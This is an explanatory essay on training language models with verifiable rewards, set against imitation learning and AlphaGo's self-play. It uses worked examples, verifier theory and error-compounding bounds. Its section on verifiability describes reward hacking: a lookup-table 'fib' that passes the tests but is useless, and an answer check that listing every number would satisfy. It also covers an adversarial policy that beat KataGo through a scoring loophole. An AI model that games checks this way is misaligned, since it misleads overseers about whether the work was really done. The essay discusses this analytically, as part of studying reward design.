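# Training AI on verifiable rewards: how it compares with AlphaGo's self-play and with imitation of human data

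## Learning from examples and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models, mostly language models, on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model produces many answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Kyars's reference book *Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* lists mathematics, code, proofs, tools and agent environments as sources of such checks.

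The older way to train a language model is imitation, which makes the model more likely to produce text that people have written. Go programs moved beyond imitation some years before language models did. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from games against itself, and became stronger than the people it had copied. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner draws the parallel, arguing that predicting human text tends towards human-level performance, while rewarding checked solutions could lead much further. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what each kind of training teaches the model.

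### Policies, attempts and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in a given situation. In Go, the situation is the board position and an action is placing a stone. The policies here are neural networks, so training changes their numerical weights, which changes the probabilities. An attempt is one run at a task, from the starting position or prompt to the end. Papers also call an attempt a "trajectory" or "rollout"; the research newsletter SemiAnalysis defines a rollout as a single try at answering a question. The reward is the number an attempt receives, which training is meant to raise.

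A verifier is a procedure that works out the reward without a person judging each attempt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a very simple example, in which the model is asked to add up all the prime numbers below 20. The verifier extracts the final number from the model's answer and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, however the model reached its answer.

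A language model is a policy over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling program draws one according to those probabilities and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

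$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Because the sampling is random, the same prompt can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Reward training depends on that variation.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools. Its actions are still tokens, but some of them form commands, such as "open this file" or "run this program". Other software runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, and the model continues from there. A single attempt can become very long. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a product page from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on a single job. A verifier may still give the whole attempt only one score at the end.

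### One programming task, two ways of training

Lambert's book also contains a task small enough to follow by hand: write a Python function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number, in the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose a programmer once solved it like this, and the solution ended up in a training set:

```python
def fib(n):
    if n <= 1:
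        return n
    return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)
```

To train by imitation, a developer feeds the model the task and the solution together. At every position the model has given some probability to the token that the programmer in fact wrote, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. Formally, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*$ is the recorded solution. Say that after the first line the model gives probability 0.5 to `if`, which is what the programmer wrote, and 0.3 to `a`, which would open a different program:

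```python
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

This second program is also correct. But the probabilities have to add up to one, so a training step that raises the probability of `if` takes probability away from the alternatives, including `a`. The loss doesn't reflect that the second program would have worked. If the programmer had made a mistake, the model would have learned it in the same way.

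To train by reward, the developer can throw the programmer's solution away and keep the task. The model writes, say, eight programs of its own. A computer runs each against three tests: `fib(0)` must return 0, `fib(1)` must return 1 and `fib(10)` must return 55. Suppose two pass, one of them recursive like the programmer's and the other a loop. Of the six failures, a few return 1 for `fib(0)`, a few stop a step early and return 34 for `fib(10)`, and one does not run at all. The two that pass get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. (Lambert notes that some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.) In its plainest form the update then follows the direction

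$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} r_i \, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $y_i$ and $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the weights that makes an attempt more likely. Imitation uses the same $\nabla \log \pi$, applied to $y^*$. So with rewards of 0 and 1, this kind of reinforcement learning amounts to imitation of the model's own successes. Both correct programs gain probability, and no one had to write either of them down. Practical algorithms usually push the failures down as well.

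Machine-learning researchers distinguish the two methods by where the data come from. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes next-token training as "off-policy" because it approximates a static, external dataset, and reinforcement learning as "on-policy" because the model learns from its own outputs. On-policy data change as the model does, so if training starts to favour the loop, the next batch of eight will contain more loops.

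Imitation provides far more information per line of code than a test result does. A pass or fail carries at most one bit for a whole program, averages about 0.8 bits when two in eight attempts pass, and does not identify which line was wrong. In the recorded solution, the single token `if`, which the model gave a probability of 0.5, already carries one bit, and each later token adds more information the less the model expected it. However, imitation does not show whether the code works, so that information has to come from the test.

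A model trained on reward learns nothing when all its attempts fail. With random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model would produce a particular 35-token program about once in $10^{175}$ attempts. Its success rate must therefore reach a usable level before reward training can work, and language models have reached that level through imitation on an enormous scale. Lambert reports that, according to several sources, reasoning training became viable with the leading models of about 2024, which suggests that earlier models did not succeed often enough to learn from it.

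Imitation needs someone who can do the task and leaves a record of doing it. Reward training needs someone to state the task and write the tests, which for Fibonacci takes little more than knowing that the tenth number is 55. After that, training mostly takes computing power. The model makes anywhere from a few to hundreds of attempts per question, according to SemiAnalysis. Lambert adds that developers may go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary training on example answers makes one or two passes. Relying on human graders would make this impractical because, as Toner points out, the model would get only as many attempts as the developer could pay people to mark, and harder tasks need more specialised markers.

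Learning from reward still requires human work, but people write fewer solutions and build many more practice environments. For a coding agent, someone has to prepare a software project with a missing feature and a way of testing for it. Dwarkesh explains in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a thousand agents can then each work on an identical copy. A shopping website is harder to use for training because the owner will block a thousand automated customers, and building a replica takes a lot of labour. Kantrowitz (2026) describes the same job for banking sites in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, where trainers have to build almost every conceivable step a user might take.

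### What "exceeding human data" can mean

Suppose the Fibonacci task had a fourth test, which requires `fib(50)` to finish within a second. The programmer's version would fail because it makes about 40 billion function calls for that input, while the loop would pass because it needs only fifty steps. Reward training would then move the model away from the programmer's version and towards the loop, provided the model produces the loop at least occasionally. The model would end up with a better program than the one example it was given for this task.

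That improves on the data in some sense, but not very impressively, since the loop is in many programming textbooks and the model presumably learned to write it from other people's code. Claims that AI can exceed human data conflate at least three different achievements, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The easiest is to score higher than the average contributor to the data. When the data mix good work with bad, that average can be low, and a model may exceed it through reliability alone. Lambert describes RLVR as taking behaviours that work only occasionally in the base model (the model before reward training) and making them robust. A model that used to write the loop two times in eight and now writes it every time has improved a great deal without learning any new program.

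Beating the best contributor, which means outscoring every person in the data on the same test, is much harder. Go allows a clear comparison because the program can play the strongest humans and each game has a winner. Toner gives the example of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, which could always learn to beat its current self, so human level was not a special point in its progress. The Fibonacci task cannot show this kind of success because a competent programmer already gets full marks.

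Producing something no person has recorded is a separate achievement, and not simply a higher level than the other two. Novelty alone is trivial, since any computer can multiply two random fifty-digit numbers and the product is almost certainly written down nowhere. A new result becomes interesting when we can also establish that it is correct and worth having, as with a proof of an open conjecture. Beating the best doesn't require novelty, since a player could in principle defeat every champion with familiar moves and fewer blunders.

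Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that after an upgrade one of the company's models began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics one after another. If the answers are correct, no training data contained them. However, this is the company's own account, and Pachocki uses it to illustrate what better next-token prediction brings, so it can't simply be counted as a success for reward training.

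### From AlphaGo to 2026

AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in March 2016. Much of the field still saw reinforcement learning as marginal. At a conference that year, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, where learning from unlabelled data made up most of it and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

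Researchers were using correct answers as a training signal for language models by 2022, in work that began with the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). The Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 paper introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in November 2024. Lambert, one of its authors, recalls that the method was going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The final name also covers tasks such as writing a Fibonacci function, where many different programs are correct and a test can recognise them. OpenAI had already released o1, the first prominent model trained this way, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with weights that anyone could download, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the approach. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, a figure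 that Palazzolo highlighted in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

On 9 February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced a coding model built by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained base. Cursor said that post-training had used more computing power than pretraining the base model. This does not establish that reinforcement learning alone used more, because post-training covers everything after the initial training on text. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, counts three methods in it: fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning's share is also unclear for Composer 2.5, released in May, because Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an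 open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, gave a comparable figure in the same month as Composer 1.5. Its head of product for agents told Kantrowitz that more than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This figure covers only what customers order from one supplier, which may differ from what they do in-house.

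None of these numbers measures how much a model learned from reward. Generating hundreds of attempts takes a lot of compute, and each attempt yields less than a bit of information, so reinforcement learning can use a large share of the compute and still account for a modest share of the learning. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki holds that pretraining creates a model's capabilities and that reinforcement learning is one of several techniques for drawing them out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested the trade-off by dividing fixed compute budgets between the two stages. It reports that with small budgets it was better to use most of the compute for pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best split moved towards reinforcement learning when performance was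 measured by how often a single attempt succeeded. When success meant at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts, more pretraining could still be the better use of the compute.

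## What makes a task verifiable

In the Fibonacci exercise, three short tests stood in for the question of whether a program works. Reward training depends on substitutions like this, and many of its difficulties start there too, because a useless program can also pass the tests:

```python
def fib(n):
    return {0: 0, 1: 1, 10: 55}[n]
```

This one looks up the three tested values in a table and crashes on any other input.

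The verifier is a function $V(x, y)$ that takes a task $x$ and an attempt $y$ and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The goal is a function $G(x, y)$ that equals 1 if the attempt does what the person who set the task wanted, and 0 otherwise. Training only uses $V$. An attempt is a false positive when $V = 1$ and $G = 0$, as with the lookup table, and a false negative when $V = 0$ and $G = 1$. For example, a programmer who counts 0 as the first Fibonacci number would return 34 for `fib(10)`, which is a fair reading of "the nth Fibonacci number" but would fail the test.

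The harm from a verifier passing bad attempts depends partly on how often the model succeeds. If only 1% of attempts are good, a verifier that wrongly passes 2% of the bad ones will give about two thirds of its rewards to bad attempts.

A task can have a definite answer and still not be verifiable in practice. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) observes that if a task has one correct answer $f(x)$, the function that returns 1 when $y = f(x)$ and 0 otherwise is a perfect verifier by definition, but that $f$ may be intractable to compute, in which case nobody can run the check. For training, a developer needs a program for $V$ that takes little enough compute to run an enormous number of times, and its outputs must agree with $G$ on the kinds of attempt the model makes. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree. It can also change without any change in the task,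 for instance when someone writes better tests.

### Checking and practising

In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argued that an AI must be able to verify what it knows, unless human designers are to vouch for all of it. His "Verification Principle" holds that what an AI can learn and keep up to date is limited to what it can check without outside help. Current training on verifiable rewards only partly meets this principle, because the check is automatic but usually sits outside the model, in a program that a developer has supplied.

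In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, treats verifiability as a matter of how far an AI can practise a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any of them. He argues that the best predictor of whether neural networks will take over a job is whether the result can be verified. In the 1980s, the best predictor for computers was whether someone could write the job's steps down as rules, as with bookkeeping.

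The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, has a longer list, and it concerns the check almost entirely:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
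5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to a single problem.

Objective truth is a condition on $G$, because people have to agree on what they want before any program can match it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* includes a proof that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate where people's judgements of the right answer irreducibly differ. If seven graders accept an essay and three reject it, any fixed verdict contradicts at least three of them. Low noise concerns how well $V$ follows $G$ once people have agreed on $G$.

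Speed and scale determine how much practice the model gets, so they overlap with Karpathy's "efficient". They can limit training even when the check is fully automatic. *RLVP* (2026) describes theorem-proving experiments in which the graphics processors running the model sat nearly idle while ordinary processors checked each proof step, so faster hardware for the model would not have helped much. Its remedy is to run many more checkers alongside each graphics processor. The bottleneck varies with the workload.

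Wei has no equivalent of "resettable", probably because most of his examples are puzzles and programming problems, where starting again only means resending the prompt. Resetting matters a lot for other tasks. Anyone can check whether a salesperson closed a deal, but the salesperson can't repeat a first pitch to the same customer. Dwarkesh's shopping websites are also hard to reset, even though an order confirmation would make a good reward.

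Most tasks don't meet the fifth condition. Wei's example of one that does is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. Any valid arrangement has a size, so a slight improvement earns a slightly better score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and builds on the ones that score well, can therefore improve its arrangements step by step. Wei concedes that most benchmarks only mark answers right or wrong, but says that averaging over many examples gives a continuous reward. Averaging does give the model a continuous score, but the condition requires ranking two wrong answers to the same question, which averaging doesn't do. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each one scores zero, whatever the model's average on other problems.

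### Why checking can be easier than solving

Solving a hard Sudoku may take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a minute or so. Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. Computer scientists formalize it with two classes of problems, P and NP. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, and in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe that some NP problems are not in P, although nobody has proved it. One candidate is 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, but checking one takes a single pass down the list.

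*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) looked for this difference in language models by having them judge proposed solutions. Relative to how well they solved the problems, the models checked solutions especially well for Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems. The paper contrasts Sudoku and 3SAT with matrix multiplication, which it treats as having no shortcut for the checker, although strictly speaking the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found one in the 1970s. Multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector exposes a wrong product at least half the time, and a few repetitions make an error very unlikely to go undetected. A task's verifiability can therefore depend on whether anyone has thought of a clever way to check it.

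Web research has the same asymmetry. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared the number of tool calls models needed to find an answer with the number they needed to check one. Checking took fewer calls on most tasks, and the difference grew as the questions got harder. This is expected, since finding an answer may mean visiting hundreds of websites, while a proposed answer supplies a name to search for.

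For much of mathematics and programming, people create the asymmetry themselves by preparing an answer key or a test suite. Suppose a competition problem has the answer 113. A checker with the key only has to compare two numbers, while a checker without it has little choice but to solve the problem again. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim calls the key "privileged information", which the verifier has during training but the model does not have when it answers. In the notation above, the verifier becomes $V(x, y, z)$, where $z$ is the key. A test suite does the same job for code. Reading a stranger's program closely can take as long as writing one, but Wei notes that test cases with ample coverage can quickly check any number of solutions.

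An answer key normally exists because somebody has already solved the problem. Kim therefore separates training a model on solved problems, in the hope that it will then solve others, from the kind of search AlphaEvolve performs, where the problem of interest is itself checkable and no one needs to know the answer beforehand. The distinction is less firm than this suggests, because some problems can be built from their answers. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the result, and so know the answer to a problem they could never have solved.

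Few unsolved problems in research mathematics have a built-in check. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI benchmarks, describes one format in which the solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a proof of a general statement. Even for those that do fit, Epoch AI warns of both false positives and false negatives.

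Wei gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task with almost no asymmetry between solving and checking, because checking the sum generally means adding the numbers again. It would still make a good training task, because an ordinary computer can do the sum almost instantly and without error, and the supply of numbers is unlimited. A task without this asymmetry can therefore be verifiable if another system can already do it with little compute and the learner cannot. However, the model then learns, at best, to match that system. Asymmetry becomes important when nothing available can do the task well, which is usually the case when people hope a model will go beyond human data.

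### Go scores and formal proofs

People finish a game of Go rather informally, even though Go looks like the ideal verifiable task. In Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher Jang explains that two players agree that the game is over and whose stones are whose, and play on if they can't agree. This includes deciding which stones are "dead", meaning still on the board but ones the opponent could certainly capture. A program can't score the game this way unless it can make the same judgement.

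Computer Go avoids the judgement by using a stricter rule. Tromp's *The game of Go* sets out the rules that programmers know as Tromp-Taylor. The game ends after two consecutive passes, and a player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that connect only to her colour. Every stone still on the board counts, dead or not, so a player who wants credit for killing a group has to capture it. Playing on to capture dead stones doesn't change the result under this kind of scoring (*Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, a 2017 forum discussion). Under territory scoring, the other common system, the extra moves can lose points. With Tromp-Taylor rules, a few lines of code can therefore work out the winner exactly.

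Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) exploited the difference between the two conventions in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent left stones scattered through territory that KataGo had, by human standards, already won. KataGo passed, the opponent passed too, and the game ended with the stray stones still there, so the surrounding area did not count for KataGo. The opponent won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo playing without lookahead search, but lost to human amateurs.

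The verifier scored these games correctly under Tromp-Taylor rules, but if the goal is to play Go well, nearly every win was a false positive. Changing the scoring would solve only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues later stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second opponent, which beat it by capturing a large group of stones. Those wins would have stood under any rules, yet amateurs could beat this opponent too. A game's score shows who won, which is not enough to establish general strength.

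Formal proofs can be checked even more strictly. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows. But it checks the proof against the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem someone had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful, and another is false because it leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, and an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. The last is trivially true and unrelated to the original theorem. According to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three. In its pilot study, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis differed from the original meaning in some way.

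In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, used Lean to prove a version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the forum thread that Nguyễn (2025) started, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, before everyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős himself had omitted a key hypothesis, so the problem as stated followed from a known result. $V$ and $G$ therefore differed before anyone wrote any code. The proof was valid, but the intended problem remained open.

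A sensible precaution is to have a person check the statement and a program check the proofs. For its benchmark of Erdős problems, Epoch AI took most of the formal statements from an existing library and generated the rest automatically. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, reviewed each generated statement. This scales well because one review covers any number of attempts at the proof. The review is hard to automate. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses tools that search for empty or refutable statements, but reports that finding many defects still requires understanding the mathematics.

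The proof checker is also software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting an invalid proof of the theorem because of a flaw that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Errors like this are surely much rarer than bad translations, and updating the checker fixes them for everyone at once.

### When the check covers only part of the goal

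The answer to Lambert's question about the sum of the prime numbers below 20 is 77. A model that counts 4 and 15 as primes and omits 19 also gets 77, because the errors cancel, and it receives full reward. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a looser check, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the correct number appears on its own anywhere in the model's output. If that rule is taken literally, a model could earn the reward on many questions by writing out every whole number up to a thousand.

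The faulty sum is a false positive only for someone who needs a sound method and not just the right number. Training on many problems helps, because a model that takes 15 for a prime will get most similar questions wrong, so better methods will earn more reward overall. This works less well for questions with few possible answers, since bad reasoning earns the reward half the time on a true-or-false question.

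Unit tests have a similar weakness, because each one checks a single input and the number of possible inputs is usually infinite. More tests would catch the lookup table at the start of this section, and a developer could generate them by running a trusted program on random inputs. They would not show whether the code is readable or whether a colleague could modify it later.

A forecast that resolves in ten years is hard to train on mainly because of the delay. The question may have an objective answer, but the model will be obsolete by the time the answer is known. Developers can instead ask about events that have already happened, as long as the model's training text ends before them. But skill at predicting the last decade may not carry over to the next.

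Forecasts also make noisy rewards. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. For a kind of event that happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21 and one who says 90% averages 0.25, so the accurate forecaster does better in the long run. On any single question, though, the overconfident forecaster has a 70% chance of scoring better.

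Sometimes people can't wait for a result and act before they can check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this "shaky verification" and gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists could make well before biologists could establish its long-term effects. Wei's milder example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to test.

Wei notes that checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. The gap is much larger for a language model, which can write the essay in seconds. Even a complete fact-check would measure only part of what the reader wants, because an essay in which every sentence is true may still be dull or leave out the main point. Developers can have another model judge the essay, but its judgments can also be wrong.

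### Does verifiability make a task easy to learn?

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional" to the task's verifiability, and AI will eventually manage every task that is both "possible to solve" and easy to check. He reasons that the five conditions maximise learning because they let the model make many updates, each carrying plenty of information.

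Taken literally, the first half is false. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute and believed to be infeasible to reverse, though nobody has proved that such one-way functions exist. Suppose a developer picks a random 256-bit number, runs it through one of these functions, and asks a model for an input that gives the same output. The check is exact and takes a tiny fraction of a second, new problems are trivial to generate, and the model can try as often as it likes. The task meets all of Karpathy's conditions and the first four of Wei's. But guessing would take something like $10^{77}$ attempts, so the model would never earn the reward. Partial credit wouldn't help either, because a well-designed function gives no sign that one wrong guess is closer than another.

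Wei would presumably answer that this task is not "possible to solve", so the claim depends heavily on what that phrase means. If it means only that a solution exists, reversing the function qualifies, and the law is wrong. If it means that AI will eventually manage the task, the law is true by definition. The most useful reading is that some feasible method exists, whether or not anyone has found it. This reading makes the law substantive, but for an open conjecture nobody can tell beforehand whether it applies. "Proportional" is also hard to take literally, since neither ease of training nor verifiability has a unit. The defensible version is that, of two otherwise similar tasks, the one with the better check will usually be easier to train for.

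As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of those proposed so far. He also remarks that a benchmark that failed his first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence considerably, because it leaves hardly any popular hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and AI might have solved those just as quickly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that tasks models solve accurately also tend to be tasks they judge accurately, but it tested models as checkers and did not train them with better or worse checks.

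The undated prediction cannot be refuted, because an unsolved task may be impossible or may need more time. Wei is more specific in one place, where he expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. Testing this would require a list of such problems fixed in advance. A better test of the underlying idea would be to give AI equal training on similar tasks and vary only the quality of the check.

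In practice, tasks do not get equal training. In April 2026, at Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), a conference for AI founders, Karpathy revised his account to include the choices that laboratories make. In the published version, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he attributes the uneven abilities of models to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Laboratories build more practice environments for valuable work such as programming, and he thinks that many other verifiable tasks get none because there is little money in them. He also gives the example that leading models may advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, although the purpose of the trip is to wash the car. The right answer is obvious and easy to check, so poor verifiability is unlikely to explain the mistake.

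His other example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes this to a large amount of chess data in the text the model learned from. Chess is about as verifiable as a task can be, but on this account the improvement came from imitation. So a model's strength in a verifiable domain doesn't by itself show that verification produced it.

This refinement makes Karpathy's view more realistic, though it lets him attribute any failure on a verifiable task to neglect. The view can still be tested, because it implies that AI should improve quickly at a neglected task with a good check once someone trains on it. Karpathy makes a similar point when he advises company founders to build their own training environments in domains the big laboratories have overlooked. Dubach (2026), in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, draws the broader lesson that verifiability mainly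 sets the order in which AI automates things. That fits Karpathy's remark in the interview that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent.

Programming offers a rough comparison that is less confounded by how much attention laboratories give a task, because they care about programming intensely. It is much easier to check automatically whether code runs than whether it is elegant. Karpathy reports that by December 2025 he had stopped needing to correct what coding agents produced, though the code was often still bloated, repetitive and "gross". He also tried repeatedly, and failed, to get models to simplify a small program of his. He suspects that training includes no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. This is one programmer's impression, but it is what one would expect if models improve most at whatever the automatic checks measure.

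## Learning by imitation and how far it can go

Karpathy believes GPT-4 learned chess from recorded games. If so, imitation can produce real skill even where a perfect verifier exists. It is harder to say whether imitation can make a model better than the players it learned from. That depends partly on what the training objective rewards and partly on how people use the model afterwards.

### What a perfect imitator would do

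For a single Fibonacci program, the imitation loss was the sum of $-\log \pi$ over its tokens. Training on a large data set lowers the average of this loss over all the recorded examples, which amounts to looking for the policy that gives the recordings the highest probability. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator answers task $x$ with $y$, the average loss splits into two parts:

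$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are, and the model can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$ is zero when $\pi$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The best policy by this measure therefore copies the demonstrators' distribution exactly, including their mistakes.

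Suppose 100 programmers write `fib(n)`. Seventy use recursion, 25 use a loop, and five write a faulty program that stops a step early. A perfect imitator writes the faulty program 5% of the time. A model that wrote it less often would have a higher loss, and a model that gave it zero probability would have an infinite loss.

### How errors compound

Trained models only come near this optimum, and small differences can add up over a long task. A policy with an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). Some mistakes are harmless or easy to correct, but an imitator may be bad at correcting them because skilled demonstrators rarely make them and so provide few examples of how to recover.

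Ross and Bagnell put a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of an attempt of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ is the expert who gave the demonstrations, and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations the expert encountered. The bound contains $T$ squared because the learner might make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and may then face unfamiliar situations and fail at all the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound allows a loss of ten steps, compared with an average loss of 0.1 of a step if mistakes had no further consequences.

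Ross and colleagues tested this with Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person drove some laps, and a simple controller learned to steer from the recordings. Its kart kept falling off, and extra laps didn't help because they were all much the same. The driver stayed on the track, so the recordings hardly showed how to recover from a bad position.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts by training a policy on the expert's recordings. The policy then drives, the expert states what they would have done in each situation it gets into, and training continues on the old and new examples together. After 15 such rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back. DAgger's controller also got stuck at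 first, but the expert then supplied the right action for those places.

For DAgger, the extra loss is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures errors in the situations the learner gets into, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. But $u$ may be as large as $T$ if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, and the bound is then quadratic in $T$ again.

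DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training. This was easy for Mario, where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, but it would take a lot of a human expert's time. As in reward training, the learner works from its own attempts. However, the target at each step is still the expert's action, so DAgger cannot favour a better one.

For many years, researchers took the quadratic penalty as a reason to prefer interactive methods like DAgger over behaviour cloning, which is imitation from a fixed set of recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the case is weaker than it looked. The older analysis counts errors step by step. Theirs instead considers how often the learner departs from the expert at any point during an attempt. Up to the first departure the two have visited the same situations,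 so this frequency is the same whether one follows the learner or the expert, and the recordings are enough to control it. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is the total reward, not the cost, $R$ is the largest total an attempt can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose between. The length of the task does not appear, but if every step can earn a reward, $R$ and the gap both grow with length, though only linearly.

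The 37% calculation assumed a 1% error rate per step, regardless of the task's length. That assumption fails under Foster and colleagues' conditions, because the bound covers the whole attempt, so the average error per step has to be lower on longer tasks. This is plausible because longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from.

The result requires the learner to use the same network at every step, as language models do, and that network must be able to represent the expert exactly. People also don't write the same response every time, and with such variable experts the gap shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. When every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations required can again grow with the square of the length, and Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this in general. For a task that ends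 in a single pass or fail, the number required still doesn't depend on length.

The paper's experiments mostly agree with the theory. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks did not noticeably widen the gap between imitator and expert. The gap did grow for a small language task, in which a model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. According to the paper, this is because longer strings need a more complex network to represent the expert.

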